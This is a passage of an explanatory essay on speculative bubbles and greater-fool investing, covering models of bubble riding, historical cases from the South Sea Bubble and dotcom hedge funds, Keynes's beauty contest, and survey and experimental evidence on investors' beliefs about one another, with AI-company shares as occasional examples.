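A trader who has just found out about the overpricing can tell that it began less than 15 months ago, because otherwise the price would already have crashed. If every starting date in that period is equally likely, the chance of a crash in the next month is about 1 in 15. The expected loss is 36% / 15, or 2.4%, which is less than the 3% gain, so the trader stays. Three months later, only 12 months of possible starting dates remain, so the chance has risen to 1 in 12. The expected loss now equals the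 3% gain, and the trader sells. So if everyone else waits three months, this trader also does best by waiting three months.

The next table repeats the calculation for a faster and a slower spread of the discovery.

| Time for all professionals to find out | Time each waits before selling | Time from first overpricing to crash | Part of the price lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 days | 3 months | 9% |
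| 24 months | 3 months | 15 months | 36% |
| 48 months | 18 months | 42 months | 72% |

Traders who learn at nearly the same time that a share is overpriced compete to sell first, which ends the bubble almost immediately. If it takes four years for all of them to find out, each one rationally holds the share for a year and a half.

The backward argument begins to work here, because each trader would like to sell a little before the others, which brings the crash forward. But an earlier crash is also smaller, so traders have less to fear from staying, and the process stops before it reaches the first day. Traders also learn slowly what other traders know. In the 24-month case, half the traders know about the overpricing after a year, but it takes two years for half of them to know that half know, and the crash comes long before then.

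Abreu and Brunnermeier's model doesn't refute the no-trade result, because it also drops another of that result's premises by including investors who really are mistaken. The professionals profit by selling their shares to these enthusiasts at the top, and if every investor were riding the bubble, none of them would have anyone to sell to.

A public event can end the bubble at once. If a surprising headline appears in month 13 and every trader who knows about the overpricing treats it as the signal to sell, the price breaks that day, because more than half of traders know by then. The headline need not contain any news about the company's value, since it only has to get traders to sell together. The same headline in month 8 would have failed, because only a third of traders would have known. Everyone would then have learned that there were too few sellers, and the sellers would have bought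 their shares back. A sudden fall in price can also act as a signal, and may lead to either a crash or a rebound.

This would explain why a market sometimes falls sharply on trivial news, but it gives no way to predict which news will cause a fall. Abreu and Brunnermeier accept that their theory also allows traders to ignore every headline. Dates that everyone knows in advance make no difference in the model. The day Anthropic's insiders become free to sell would therefore not by itself coordinate traders, although the extra shares could still lower the price.

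The model's weakest assumption is that early sales do not affect the price. If each sale lowered the price a little, traders could work out how many others had sold and when the overpricing began. Abreu and Brunnermeier believe that their main results would still hold if other trades partly hid these sales, but they do not prove it.

Their professionals also own the shares from the start, so the model does more to explain why they don't sell than why anyone would buy. A 1990 model by Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann gives a reason to buy. When good news arrives, the informed traders in this model buy more than the news justifies, because the higher price will attract extrapolators, who will buy the shares from them at a still higher price. In *Optimal Bubble Riding* (Tangpi and Wang, 2024), new traders also push up the price when they arrive, and someone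 who joins just after a large crowd can be at a serious disadvantage.

### Hedge funds in the dotcom years

Hedge funds, which invest for wealthy people and institutions, can sell short, so they should be among the first to bet against an overpriced market. Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, examined the quarterly filings of 53 hedge fund managers from 1998 to 2000. They defined technology shares as the fifth of Nasdaq companies with the highest prices relative to sales. An index of these shares quadrupled in about two years, peaked in March 2000 and lost more than half its gains by the end of that year.

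| End of | Technology shares in hedge funds' portfolios | Technology shares in the whole US market |
|---|---|---|
| June 1999 | 16% | 14% |
| September 1999 | 29% | 17% |
| March 2000 | 31% | 21% |

The managers bought technology shares in the summer of 1999, just before prices nearly doubled in five months. Their holdings were largest relative to the market that September, and by the end of 2000 they held about the same proportion of technology shares as everyone else.

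The filings do not include short sales, so the managers might also have been betting against the same shares. Brunnermeier and Nagel checked this by comparing the funds' monthly returns with those of technology shares. The funds' returns still rose and fell with them, which suggests that the managers used short sales mainly to protect against a fall in the overall market.

The managers also tended to cut their holdings in a technology company before its price collapsed and buy shares in others that were still rising. A portfolio copying their technology holdings would have beaten similar shares by about 4.5% a quarter, or 19% a year. They had no similar success with shares outside technology.

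This timing is better evidence of riding than the holdings alone. A manager who sincerely believed in the internet would have had little reason to sell one stock after another shortly before each fell. Trend-following probably doesn't explain all of the gain either, because Brunnermeier and Nagel adjusted for the tendency of recent winners to keep rising. But managers can be good at judging other investors' moods without having any view of what a company is worth. The 53 managers owned only about 0.3% of all US shares, so their trades can show how sophisticated investors behaved but can't explain the boom.

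*Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011) covers a wider group of investors and finds that institutions bought more of the newly issued technology shares than individuals did, with hedge funds the most aggressive buyers. In March 2000 institutions of many kinds sold, while individuals bought faster than before. This roughly matches Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, which predicts that professionals will sell together and enthusiasts will buy their shares.

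One manager's beliefs are also on record. Stanley Druckenmiller ran the $8.2 billion Quantum Fund for the investor George Soros. He predicted the end of the internet boom too early, in 1999, and was heavily invested when it came. He resigned in April 2000 after large losses. Asked why he had not sold shares he knew to be overvalued, he answered, "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth." He was right that the shares were overvalued but wrong about when prices would fall, and a buyer who plans to resell depends on getting that timing right. He gave this explanation afterwards, but it made him look worse than a claim of honest error would have, which is a reason to believe it.

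### The South Sea Bubble

Shares in the South Sea Company, which took over much of the British government's debt, rose several-fold in the first half of 1720 and lost most of the gain by the end of the year. In *Riding the South Sea Bubble*, Temin and Voth (2004) use daily trading records to argue that Hoare's Bank, a young London bank, invested in the shares knowing they were in a bubble. The bank made a profit of about £28,000, according to *South Sea Bubble (1720)*, an online summary that draws on their work.

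Temin and Voth conclude from the case of Hoare's Bank that predictable enthusiasm among other investors can be enough to keep an informed trader from selling during a bubble until some event leads traders to sell together. They found that the usual explanations for holding an overpriced share don't apply to the bank, because neither limits on short sales nor conflicts between an investment manager and the owners of the money constrained it.

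Hoare's is only one bank, however, and an unusually successful one. Historians can read its ledgers partly because it is still in business, and a firm ruined by the bubble would probably have left fewer records. For *Credit Provision and Stock Trading*, Braggion, Frehen and Jerphanion collected every trade in three major British companies in 1720 and found that people who held loans tended to buy after prices had risen and lost heavily. Later surveys and trading records also suggest that most people who try to ride a bubble lose money.

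Thomas Guy, who founded Guy's Hospital in London largely with his South Sea profits, made a fortune even though he sold his shares months before the peak. According to Financial History (2018), he sold at an average of £420, which was more than four times what he had paid but about half the later peak. He also bet against the price by selling call options, which obliged him to supply shares at a fixed price if the buyers asked for them. He lost money on these because the price kept rising, though they would have been very profitable if they had expired a month later.

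### Managers judged against an index

Most professional investors manage other people's money, and their clients usually compare them with an index of the whole market. This can make an overpriced share worth holding even for a manager who doesn't know when its price will fall.

Suppose technology shares make up 21% of an index, as they did in March 2000, and a manager who thinks they are worth half their price owns none. If technology shares rise 50% and other shares stay flat, the index gains 10.5% and the manager gains nothing. If technology shares halve instead, the manager beats the index by the same 10.5 points. But clients who see the manager fall behind first may withdraw their money before technology shares fall. A manager who holds 21% in technology will lose money in the crash but will probably keep the clients.

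Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in 1997 that the risk of client withdrawals leads fund managers to bet less against wrong prices. A manager who makes such a bet has the worst results when the price is most wrong. If clients then withdraw their money, the manager has to close the bet at a loss just when it has become most attractive. Brunnermeier and Nagel cite evidence that clients do leave both mutual funds and hedge funds after poor results, even though hedge funds often have rules that slow withdrawals.

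Tiger Management had the smallest technology holdings of the large hedge fund managers in their study. Its founder, Julian Robertson, thought technology shares were overvalued and refused to buy them. The fund could not keep up with rivals who owned them, and Robertson closed it in March 2000, the month the Nasdaq peaked. Druckenmiller, who had held technology shares too long, resigned within weeks of the closure.

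Abreu and Brunnermeier note that their model can include a penalty for lagging behind a rising market. In the 24-month example, suppose that being out of the market costs a manager the equivalent of 1% a month in lost clients and reputation. Staying in is then worth 4% a month instead of 3%. Each trader waits about ten months instead of three, and the crash comes after 22 months and takes away 48% of the price. Clients who press managers not to miss out can therefore end up with larger losses.

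Fees can push managers in the same direction, as Franklin Allen and Gary Gorton argued in 1993. Say a manager keeps 20% of any profit but bears none of the losses, and a $60 share is equally likely to go to $75 or to $30. The clients lose $7.50 a share on average before fees. The manager earns $3 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $1.50. Buying the share therefore makes sense for the manager even though it is a bad bet for the clients.

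One of these managers wants to avoid falling behind the index, and the other is gambling with someone else's money. Neither needs to expect a greater fool to turn up. Judged only by their holdings, they could be mistaken for believers or for people riding a bubble, so large professional holdings of Nvidia are weak evidence that the investors think it is worth the price.

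## Why prices follow what investors think others think

A fund manager who buys Nvidia shares to avoid falling behind an index is responding more to other investors than to the company. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), the economist John Maynard Keynes thought that most professional investors worked this way, and he did not think them foolish. He pointed out that it makes no sense to pay 25 for a share you believe is worth 30 if you expect the market to value it at 20 in three months. By the same reasoning, an investor may buy a share they think is too expensive if they expect the market to value it even higher later.

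### The newspaper contest

Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition. Readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose choice comes closest to the entrants' average preference. Readers who pick their own favourites will probably lose. Picking the faces that most people like is better, but the other readers are trying to do that too. A careful competitor therefore tries to work out "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be". Keynes called this the third degree and believed that some people practise the fourth, fifth and higher degrees.

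A short-term shareholder has the same problem, since the resale price also depends on what buyers expect later buyers to pay. The company's value matters to the shareholder only if it affects those expectations before they sell. The problem is less severe for shares, though, because a company eventually pays out cash or fails to, while nobody ever finds out which face was the prettiest.

Keynes accepted that some patient investors ignore the crowd, and he thought it mattered a great deal how much influence they had. But he saw several reasons why they might not make money from investors who try to guess what the crowd will do next. He thought that forecasting a company's distant profits was harder than guessing the crowd's next move. Patient investors also need larger reserves and can't safely borrow much. If they manage money for a committee, it will think them rash, since, as Keynes wrote,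 "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally".

### Why public information counts for more than it should

*Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets* (Allen, Morris and Shin, 2006) turns the contest into a model of share prices in which the share eventually pays out. Every investor sees the same public signal, such as a widely read report, and has some private information. The *precision* of each source is one divided by the variance of its errors.

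Call the share's true value V, the public report's estimate P and one investor's private estimate X. The report has precision a and the private information has precision b. Let w = b / (a + b), the private information's share of the total precision. The investor's best estimate of the value weights each source by its precision:

own estimate = (1 − w)P + wX

Across many investors, the errors in private information cancel out, so the average estimate is (1 − w)P + wV. The error in the report remains because everyone has read the same report.

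Now ask the investor to guess that average. The investor knows P but not V, and has to use their own estimate in place of V:

guess of the average = (1 − w)P + w[(1 − w)P + wX] = (1 − w²)P + w²X

Each further round multiplies the weight on private information by w again. If the first round is the investor's own estimate, the weight on the report in round n is

1 − wⁿ = 1 − (b / (a + b))ⁿ

When the two sources are equally precise, w is 1/2, and the weight on the report rises from 1/2 to 3/4 to 7/8.

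Take an invented share whose true value is $40, although a popular report puts it at $80.

| Round | Weight on the report, equal precision | Average answer | Weight on the report, private information three times as precise | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $60 | 25% | $50 |
| 2 | 75% | $70 | 44% | $57.50 |
| 3 | 87.5% | $75 | 58% | $63.13 |
| 10 | 99.9% | $79.96 | 94% | $77.75 |

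Allen, Morris and Shin get from guesses to prices by assuming that each investor buys on one trading date and sells on the next. On the last date, buyers care about what the share will pay, so with equal precision its price is $60. One date earlier, buyers care about the price on the last date, so they pay $70. With ten dates left, the price would start just below $80 and drift down as the end approached.

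Some of the buyers at $70 are greater-fool buyers. For example, an investor whose private information points to $50 values the share at $65, but buys it at $70 because they expect to sell it for $72.50. This can happen without a ban on short sales or groups that read the same evidence differently, both of which the premium in Harrison and Kreps's market relied on.

This buyer will lose money, because the next price will be about $60. But the buyer's reasoning was sound, since the report could just as easily have been too low. If the share had really been worth $120, it would have cost $90 and then risen to $100. The model therefore explains why prices stay too close to public information, which can make them too low as well as too high. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not produce the steep rise and sudden crash of a typical bubble.

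The formula is exact only when investors can't learn anything from prices about other people's private information, as happens when investors are extremely cautious. Otherwise they learn something from the price, and this brings the price closer to their average estimate of value. The formula also depends on short holding periods. In a version with two trading dates and investors who hold the share until it pays out, the price is $60 on both dates. Real markets contain both short-term and long-term investors, so the effect should be weaker than in the table.

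The model suggests that a widely repeated story can move an AI company's share price more than the information in it justifies. An investor whose employer gets little use out of a company's product has learned something about the company, but little about what other investors think. A claim that has been on every front page is a better guide to their opinions, even if it is less informative about the company. Ten newspapers repeating the claim add no evidence that it is true, but they make it more certain that other people have heard it. The effect should be largest when cash payouts are many years and many resales of the shares away, as they are for much of the AI industry.

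### A test with analysts' recommendations

Cremers, Pareek and Sautner (2021), in *Short-Term Institutions, Analyst Recommendations, and Mispricing*, give an example from the financial crisis. Citigroup's shares fell sharply after the analyst Meredith Whitney downgraded the bank, although her downgrade seemed only to repeat what other analysts had already written. The researchers think investors reacted because they expected Whitney to influence other investors.

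They then tested the idea on US shares, using analysts' recommendations as the public signal. If short-term owners give public signals too much weight, the prices of the shares they hold should overreact to recommendations and later reverse. Among the fifth of shares whose institutional owners traded most, those that analysts liked best had done well and then did badly. Selling these and buying the ones analysts liked least earned an abnormal return of 8.3% a year.

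Cremers, Pareek and Sautner found that the reversals were larger when a company had just published its earnings. This is hard to explain if short-term institutions were simply letting analysts do their research for them, because they should depend less on recommendations when they have other information to use. The reversals were also larger for companies with volatile earnings, heavy research spending and many intangible assets, where private information is probably less precise. An AI developer would fit that description.

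This is good evidence that public signals have too much influence on some prices, but the researchers observed trades and prices, not beliefs. *Beauty Contests Under Private Information and Diverse Beliefs*, a Stanford working paper, objects that nobody can observe private information, so models based on it can explain anything. That goes too far, because the reversals could have turned out smaller where private information was poor. The paper has a stronger objection, that there is no reason to assume investors have private information about something like the profits of the whole S&P 500. This applies less to a single company, whose customers and staff know things that outsiders don't.

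### How many steps people reason

The model's investors can in principle forecast the next price however many rounds of guessing lie behind it, but real people may stop after far fewer rounds. Their answers in Keynes's contest can't show where they stop, because someone who expects an average answer of 50 and wants to match it says 50, and so does someone who expects everyone else to reason that way.

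In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) changed the target to separate the steps of reasoning. Groups of 15 to 18 people each chose a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two-thirds of the group's average won 20 Deutschmarks, about $13. The average can't exceed 100, so no one should choose more than 67. If everyone realises this, no one should choose more than 44. Repeating the reasoning lowers the limit to 30, and so on. If everyone is rational and this is common knowledge, everyone should choose 0.

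A player who expects the others to choose at random, averaging 50, should choose 33. A player who expects the others to choose 33 should choose 22, and one who expects 22 should choose 15. Economists call this *level-k reasoning*. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others, a level-1 player assumes everyone else is at level 0, a level-2 player assumes everyone else is at level 1, and so on.

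In the first round of the two-thirds game, the average choice was 36.73, and none of the 67 players chose 0. Almost half chose numbers close to 33 or 22, which take one or two steps of reasoning, and at most a tenth reasoned three or more steps. The best choice would have been about 25, so a player who reasoned all the way to 0 would have done worse than one who stopped after two steps.

Each group played four rounds and saw the results after each one. The averages fell every time, ending between 3 and 17, because players started from a lower number each round, not because they reasoned further ahead. Nagel measured their choices against the previous round's average and found that two steps was still the most common depth of reasoning. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) reports that other experiments also find most people at levels 1 and 2, while trained game theorists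 choose numbers closer to 0.

Choosing when to leave an overpriced market is a similar problem, because traders gain by selling a little before everyone else. The argument that the chain of buyers must unravel corresponds to answering 0. A trader who sells immediately because of this argument may be right about how perfectly logical people would behave but still miss months of gains because other traders aren't perfectly logical.

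Investors who think only one or two steps about others still rely heavily on public information. If the public report and their private information are equally precise, an investor who assumes that others simply pay what they think a share is worth gives the report a weight of 3/4. An investor who reasons one step further gives it 7/8. In the invented market, they would pay $70 and $75 for a share that they value at $60 on average. Even this may assume too much of them. Shapiro, Shi and Zillante (2009) tested level-k reasoning in a game with public and private signals. It predicted people's choices well when they all had the same information and a strong reason to match one another, but much less well when they had private information. Stock market investors have plenty of private information, so the number of steps people take in the guessing game probably won't carry over to them.

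### Stories that spread like infections

Unlike the report in the model, a company's story rarely reaches every investor at the same moment. In *Narrative Economics*, the economist Robert Shiller (2017) proposed using the mathematics of epidemics to study popular stories. He uses "narrative" to mean a simple story or explanation, true or not, that people want to pass on because it stirs other people's emotions or seems to serve their own interests.

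The standard epidemic model, from 1927, divides a population into three groups. For a story, S is the number of people who have not yet caught it, I is the number who are spreading it, and R is the number who have lost interest. At each moment,

- S changes by −cSI
- I changes by cSI − rI
- R changes by rI

Here c measures how catching the story is and r how quickly people tire of it. The number of people spreading the story rises, peaks and falls, even though c and r never change. How far it gets depends on how many people each teller would win over in a population that had never heard it. In a group of 100 with one person telling the story at first, the equations give these results:

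| People each teller wins over at the start | People the story eventually reaches |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 |
| 1.1 | 24 |
| 1.5 | 59 |
| 2 | 80 |
| 10 (Shiller's example) | almost all 100 |

A greater-fool buyer needs to know how many people have yet to believe the story. In Shiller's example, talk peaks when 67 people are spreading the story and only ten do not yet believe it, so few new buyers remain. But if each teller convinces two people, half the population is still unconvinced at the peak. Someone who knew only that a company was widely talked about could not tell whether many or few new buyers remained.

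Shiller's examples include the Laffer curve, the idea that cutting high tax rates can raise more revenue. The idea was old but became famous after the journalist Jude Wanniski wrote in 1978 that the economist Arthur Laffer had drawn it on a restaurant napkin. Newspaper mentions rose sharply, peaked in 1981 and declined for years, roughly as the model predicts. In *Review of “Narrative Economics”*, which covers Shiller's later book, Giraud (2021) doubts that the napkin story made the idea famous. Wanniski belonged to a political network that worked hard to promote the idea, and a curve of newspaper mentions looks much the same whether a story spreads because people like it or because a group promotes it. AI companies also have people whose job is to promote their stories.

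It is also hard to tell whether stories move the economy or just follow it. Portes (2020) makes this objection to Shiller's book in *Story Time*, and Shiller had conceded in 2017 that no controlled experiment had settled the matter. The problem is especially bad with shares, because a rising price is itself a good story. However, Shiller also found in a survey that investors who had recently had an earthquake within 30 miles thought a stock market crash more likely. Share prices don't cause earthquakes, so this is decent evidence that vivid events can change people's expectations of the market, though not that they change prices.

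Even if stories move prices, the model is much better at describing an epidemic afterwards than at forecasting one. Suppose the number of people telling a story grows by 10% a day. If each teller wins over 0.12 people a day and 2% of tellers lose interest each day, the story will reach nearly everyone. If each wins over 0.6 people a day and half lose interest each day, it will reach only about a third. The two curves look the same in the early days. *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models* (Melikechi, Young and colleagues, 2021) analyses this difficulty for diseases. *Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) concludes that forecasters can calculate the chances of different outcomes but can't calculate an epidemic's turning point with certainty before it arrives.

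The popularity of online posts is no easier to forecast. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016), the best model explained less than half of the variation in how widely Twitter posts spread. *SIR-Hawkes* (2017) found that some posts were likely either to die out early or to become very popular, with no way to tell which at the start. Forecasts improved as more of the spread became visible, but later forecasts are less helpful to someone buying shares, since the price may well have risen by then.

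### When a sceptic should buy

Suppose an investor thinks an AI company's claims are empty and its shares are worth $20, but the shares trade at $60 because many other people believe the claims. The price already reflects that belief, so the sceptic would profit from buying only if it spread or grew stronger. Keynes similarly described professional investors as trying to foresee changes in the market's valuation slightly before the public does.

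Suppose the sceptic expects new believers to raise the price to $72. Each month there is a 3% chance that something exposes the claims and the price drops to $20 before the sceptic can sell. If we ignore interest, the sceptic's expected payoff depends heavily on how long the price takes to reach $72.

| Months until the sale at $72 | Chance that the claims survive | Average proceeds | Worth paying $60? |
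|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91% | $67.46 | Yes |
| 6 | 83% | $63.31 | Yes |
| 12 | 69% | $56.08 | No |
| 24 | 48% | $45.03 | No |

With these numbers, buying makes sense only if the investor sells within about eight and a half months.

The sceptic also has to be able to sell the shares without lowering their price too much. A sale after six months must bring in at least $68 to break even on average. If the shares trade so thinly that selling pushes the price down by 10%, the sceptic would receive only $64.80 and should not buy. This risk is minor for a company like Nvidia but serious for a tiny listed company or a private AI developer whose shares rarely trade.

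Selling short does a sceptic little good while what they know stays private. Allen and colleagues cite earlier research showing that traders won't act on private information unless they expect the price to reflect it by the time they close their position. A sceptic who can prove that the product doesn't work could sell short and then publish the proof. Once everyone has read it, the proof becomes a public signal too, and pushes the price down as strongly as the original story pushed it up.

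The hardest thing to judge is how many other shareholders are sceptics with the same plan. Their buying may already have helped to push the price up to $60, and they will want to sell at about the same time. If their selling keeps the price below $68, the plan fails even though the public still believes the story. Keynes thought professionals could play this game without any gullible outsiders, and compared it to Old Maid, in which the loser is whoever is left holding a particular card. They could, but as with Tirole's hot potato, they can't all profit, so buying makes sense only to someone who expects to sell before the rest.

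A sceptic has a better chance when other investors are a mix of sceptics and believers, but only if the sceptic can estimate the proportions well. The same uncertainty keeps informed traders waiting in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model. The sceptic can't learn the mix from the share price, so the only direct way to find out is to ask investors what they think of the company and what they think other investors believe.

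## What surveys show about investors' beliefs about one another

Researchers have asked American investors both questions since 1989, in a survey that Robert Shiller started. Schmidt-Engelbertz and Vasudevan (2024), in *Speculating on Higher Order Beliefs*, analysed about 12,000 responses from July 2001 to April 2023. The questions concern the US stock market as a whole, so the answers can show how common greater-fool reasoning is, but not which AI companies it affects.

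### Answers to Shiller's survey

Every month a survey firm mails the questionnaire to 500 people in households with incomes above $150,000 and to 500 investment managers and financial advisers. Fewer than one in twenty reply. The managers and advisers count as "institutional" investors, although half of those who reply manage $25 million of shares or less.

| Statement | Individuals who agreed | Institutional investors who agreed |
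|---|---|---|
| "Many people are showing a great deal of excitement and optimism" about US shares, and I must be careful not to let them influence me | 59% | 52% |
| The same, with "pessimism" | 62% | 62% |
| Prices will eventually drop substantially, but "I advise being relatively heavily invested in stocks for the time being" because they will probably rise for a while | 35% | 33% |
| Prices will eventually rise substantially, but I advise holding fewer shares for now because they will probably drop for a while | 35% | 32% |
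| Share prices are too high compared with true or sensible value | 37% | 30% |

About a third of each group agreed with the third statement, which comes close to describing someone who rides a bubble. Schmidt-Engelbertz and Vasudevan conclude that speculation against one's own valuation is "the rule, not the exception" in the US market. But they also count people who agreed with the fourth statement, who were staying out of a market they expected to rise. Roughly six in ten individuals agreed with at least one of the two statements, but only the third relates to greater-fool buying.

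Even the 35% probably includes many people who were not greater-fool buyers. An investor may expect a large drop because they expect a recession, not because they think shares cost too much today. More institutional respondents agreed with the third statement than thought prices were too high, so some must have expected a drop without considering the market overpriced. Respondents also reported their advice, not their trades, and someone who is "heavily invested" may have kept shares bought years earlier.

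The first statement is also ambiguous because it makes two claims at once, neither of which is that other people are *too* optimistic. At least 21% of individuals agreed with both the first and the second statement, so they saw a great deal of both optimism and pessimism around them at the same time. Schmidt-Engelbertz and Vasudevan defend their reading by noting that respondents who saw more optimism than pessimism were more likely to call shares overpriced. The correlation is 0.59 between monthly averages but only 0.28 between individual answers (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). Individual answers are therefore a poor guide to what each respondent meant, although the monthly averages are a fair guide to what investors as a group thought of the crowd.

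These figures are from the 2024 working paper. In the published version, *Speculating on Higher-Order Beliefs* (Review of Financial Studies, 2025), Schmidt-Engelbertz and Vasudevan again conclude that investors' beliefs about one another give them substantial reasons to take positions that conflict with their own valuations.

### Expecting to gain from other people's optimism

Shiller's respondents also forecast how much the Dow Jones share index would change over periods from one month to ten years. To compare these forecasts with respondents' beliefs about other investors, Schmidt-Engelbertz and Vasudevan gave each month a score that rises when more respondents see optimism around them and fewer see pessimism. If half of all respondents switched from "false" to "true" on the optimism statement, the score would rise by one point.

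In months when the score was one point higher, the average forecast was about 1.6 percentage points higher for the next month but 2.1 points lower for the next year. So when investors saw others as too optimistic, they expected prices to rise briefly and then fall by more. Anyone with those expectations has a reason to buy into an overpriced market and sell soon afterwards.

However, the link with short-run gains disappears when we compare people who answered in the same month. Respondents who saw more optimism around them expected lower returns over the year than others did, but almost the same return over the next month. This weakens the greater-fool interpretation, which requires the same person to think others are too optimistic and expect to profit quickly from it. Good economic news might instead raise everyone's short-run forecasts and, separately, make other people's excitement easier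 to notice. The third statement in the table is better evidence on this point, because everyone who agreed with it expected both a rise and a later drop.

Some investors seem to act on the short-run forecasts. Funds can quickly change their exposure to the market with futures, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price on a later date. From 2006 onwards, respondents' forecasts for the next month explained about 24% of the variation in funds' positions in Dow futures, while their forecasts for the next year explained almost none. Schmidt-Engelbertz and Vasudevan could not match respondents to trades, though, so the funds may have been reacting to the same news as the respondents.

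Trading on these forecasts would have lost money. Schmidt-Engelbertz and Vasudevan tested a strategy that bought the market when the average one-month forecast was positive and bet against it when the forecast was negative, with larger bets when the forecast was further from zero. The strategy had a *Sharpe ratio* of −0.29. This ratio is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of returns (a measure of how widely they swing). If the strategy's returns had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points a year, it would have lost an average of 2.9 points a year. The ratio was −0.32 for individuals' forecasts and −0.15 for institutions'.

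Bad luck could explain some of this. By a rough calculation, a strategy with no forecasting ability would do at least as badly over 22 years about one time in eleven. The result is good evidence that respondents could not time the market, but weaker evidence that they were reliably wrong. *Who is on the Other Side of Your Trade?* (2026), an article for ordinary investors from Purdue's Daniels School, goes further and concludes that many households who try to exploit others' mistakes are handing profits to better-informed traders. That is plausible, but the survey cannot show who took the other side of these trades.

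### Greater fools who may not exist

Schmidt-Engelbertz and Vasudevan built a model to explain the survey answers. In it, investors keep speculating on other people's optimism, even though it doesn't make them money, because they are wrong about the other investors, though on average they are right about what shares are worth.

Suppose good economic news raises the value of a share from $100 to $104. Speculators estimate this correctly, but they believe everyone else trades naively on their own valuation and overestimates how long good times last. They expect these naive investors to value the share at $112. When they see a price of $107, they conclude the others have not yet fully taken in the news, so they buy and wait for the price to reach $112.

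But the naive investors do not exist. The other people in the market are speculators with the same plan and well-informed traders who are happy to sell to them. The speculators' own buying has pushed the price $3 above value, and when no more buyers arrive, the price falls back to $104.

Schmidt-Engelbertz and Vasudevan then let the speculators use level-k reasoning, so that they realise others are speculating too. Each extra step of reasoning reduces the overpricing, and with unlimited steps it disappears. The speculators in this model are themselves the greater fools, because each underestimates how strategic the others are, whereas in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model professionals profit by selling to mistaken enthusiasts.

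The model explains why respondents might call the market overpriced, recommend it anyway and then lose money. But Schmidt-Engelbertz and Vasudevan designed it to fit those answers, so they don't independently test it. They accept that other mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that other investors chase past returns, could produce similar answers.

### Does other people's optimism make investors buy?

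Two studies asked investors what they thought others expected, and reached opposite results. *Second-order Beliefs and the Individual Investor* (Egan, Merkle and Weber, 2014) found that people who thought others were more optimistic put more money into shares. *Higher-Order Beliefs and Risky Asset Holdings* (Gorodnichenko and Yin, 2024) found that raising people's estimates of others' optimism led them to hold fewer shares.

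Merkle's doctoral thesis, *Investor Beliefs and Actions* (2011), describes an earlier version of the first study in detail. It covers 617 clients of Barclays Stockbrokers in Britain, who answered up to six rounds of questions between September 2008 and December 2009. They forecast the British stock market's return over the next three months, guessed how other respondents' forecasts would be distributed, and divided an imaginary £100,000 between shares and a safe investment. Investors who thought others expected a return 10 percentage points higher put about 6.6 percentage points more of the money into shares. This held after allowing for their own forecasts, views of the risks and willingness to take them.

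That result fits Keynes's contest, but it is not evidence of greater-fool buying, because these investors mostly thought others were less optimistic than they were. In March 2009, 64% of them expected shares to rise by at least 3%, but on average they guessed that only 35% of respondents did. Someone who likes shares but holds back because others seem pessimistic resembles Keynes's investor, who avoids a cheap share if the market will soon value it even lower. A greater-fool buyer thinks a share is overpriced but buys it because others seem optimistic.

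Investors' guesses about others were also poor, and anyone who buys in order to resell needs to guess much better. Only about a quarter of investors did better than they would have by assuming an even split across the five possible answers, and in December 2008 only 6% did.

Gorodnichenko and Yin ran an experiment, which is a better way to find out whether a belief causes a decision. In November 2023 they asked 3,372 working Americans who owned shares to forecast the S&P 500 and to estimate other investors' forecasts. They then told one randomly chosen group that company earnings had grown by only 2% over the past year. They told another that investors in the survey expected a return of only 3.21%, compared with a past average of 9%. A control group saw neither message.

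The message about earnings lowered people's own forecasts and their estimates of others' forecasts by about one percentage point each. The message about other investors lowered estimates of others' forecasts by 1.4 points but hardly changed people's own. This difference let Gorodnichenko and Yin separate the effects of the two beliefs. Three months later they asked what people owned:

- If an investor's own forecast was 10 points higher, they held 14.6 percentage points more of their wealth in shares and similar risky assets.
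- If their estimate of others' forecasts was 10 points higher and their own forecast was unchanged, they held 14.2 points less.

When Gorodnichenko and Yin did not hold people's own forecasts fixed, the second effect fell to 5.8 points and could have been due to chance. The two beliefs tend to move together, so their opposite effects partly cancel out. The 10-point change is also much larger than any average change the messages produced. A 1.4-point change would shift about 2% of a person's wealth, which is still a large effect for a one-sentence message.

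### How both results can be true

An investor can profit from other people's optimism only if it has not yet raised the price. Suppose an investor thinks a share is worth $50 and learns that others value it at $60. If it still costs $52, the investor can buy it and sell it to them at a profit. If it already costs $60, the investor has nothing to gain by reselling it to them, and their optimism is a reason to distrust the price.

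In Gorodnichenko and Yin's theory, investors who think they are faster than others buy when they expect others to be optimistic. Slower investors can't get in first, so they use the price to learn about the company. Gorodnichenko and Yin explain in their December 2024 revision that slow investors who expected others to be very optimistic find the actual price disappointing, so they conclude that the company's prospects are worse than they had thought and hold fewer shares.

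Most people in the experiment thought they were slow to react to important news. On average, participants believed they took 15.5 days and other investors took 8.7 days, and only 22.5% thought they were faster. Those who considered themselves slower reacted more negatively to others' optimism, as the theory predicts, though the groups were too small to be sure of the difference.

The Barclays clients were keener investors, who spent about six hours a week on trading or research. Nearly nine in ten of those asked believed that skilled investors could earn above-average returns for the risk they took. They may have thought they could act before prices moved, but Egan and colleagues did not test this. The methods may also explain part of the difference. The Barclays study measured how people divided imaginary money, and it could not rule out that people who believed other investors were optimistic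 were simply more optimistic themselves.

The experiment is the stronger evidence about typical small investors, and it suggests that for them, other people's optimism is usually a reason to hold back. Greater-fool buying could still be common among the minority who think they are fast. But neither study included a question about whether other investors would become *more* optimistic, which is what someone who plans to resell most needs to know.

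### Extrapolation as a rival explanation

Perhaps most people who buy after prices have risen give no thought to other investors and just expect the rise to continue. In 2014, Robin Greenwood and Andrei Shleifer found strong evidence of such extrapolation in surveys of individual investors and company finance chiefs, and in the forecasts in investment newsletters. Investors, finance chiefs and newsletter writers all expected higher returns after the market had done well.

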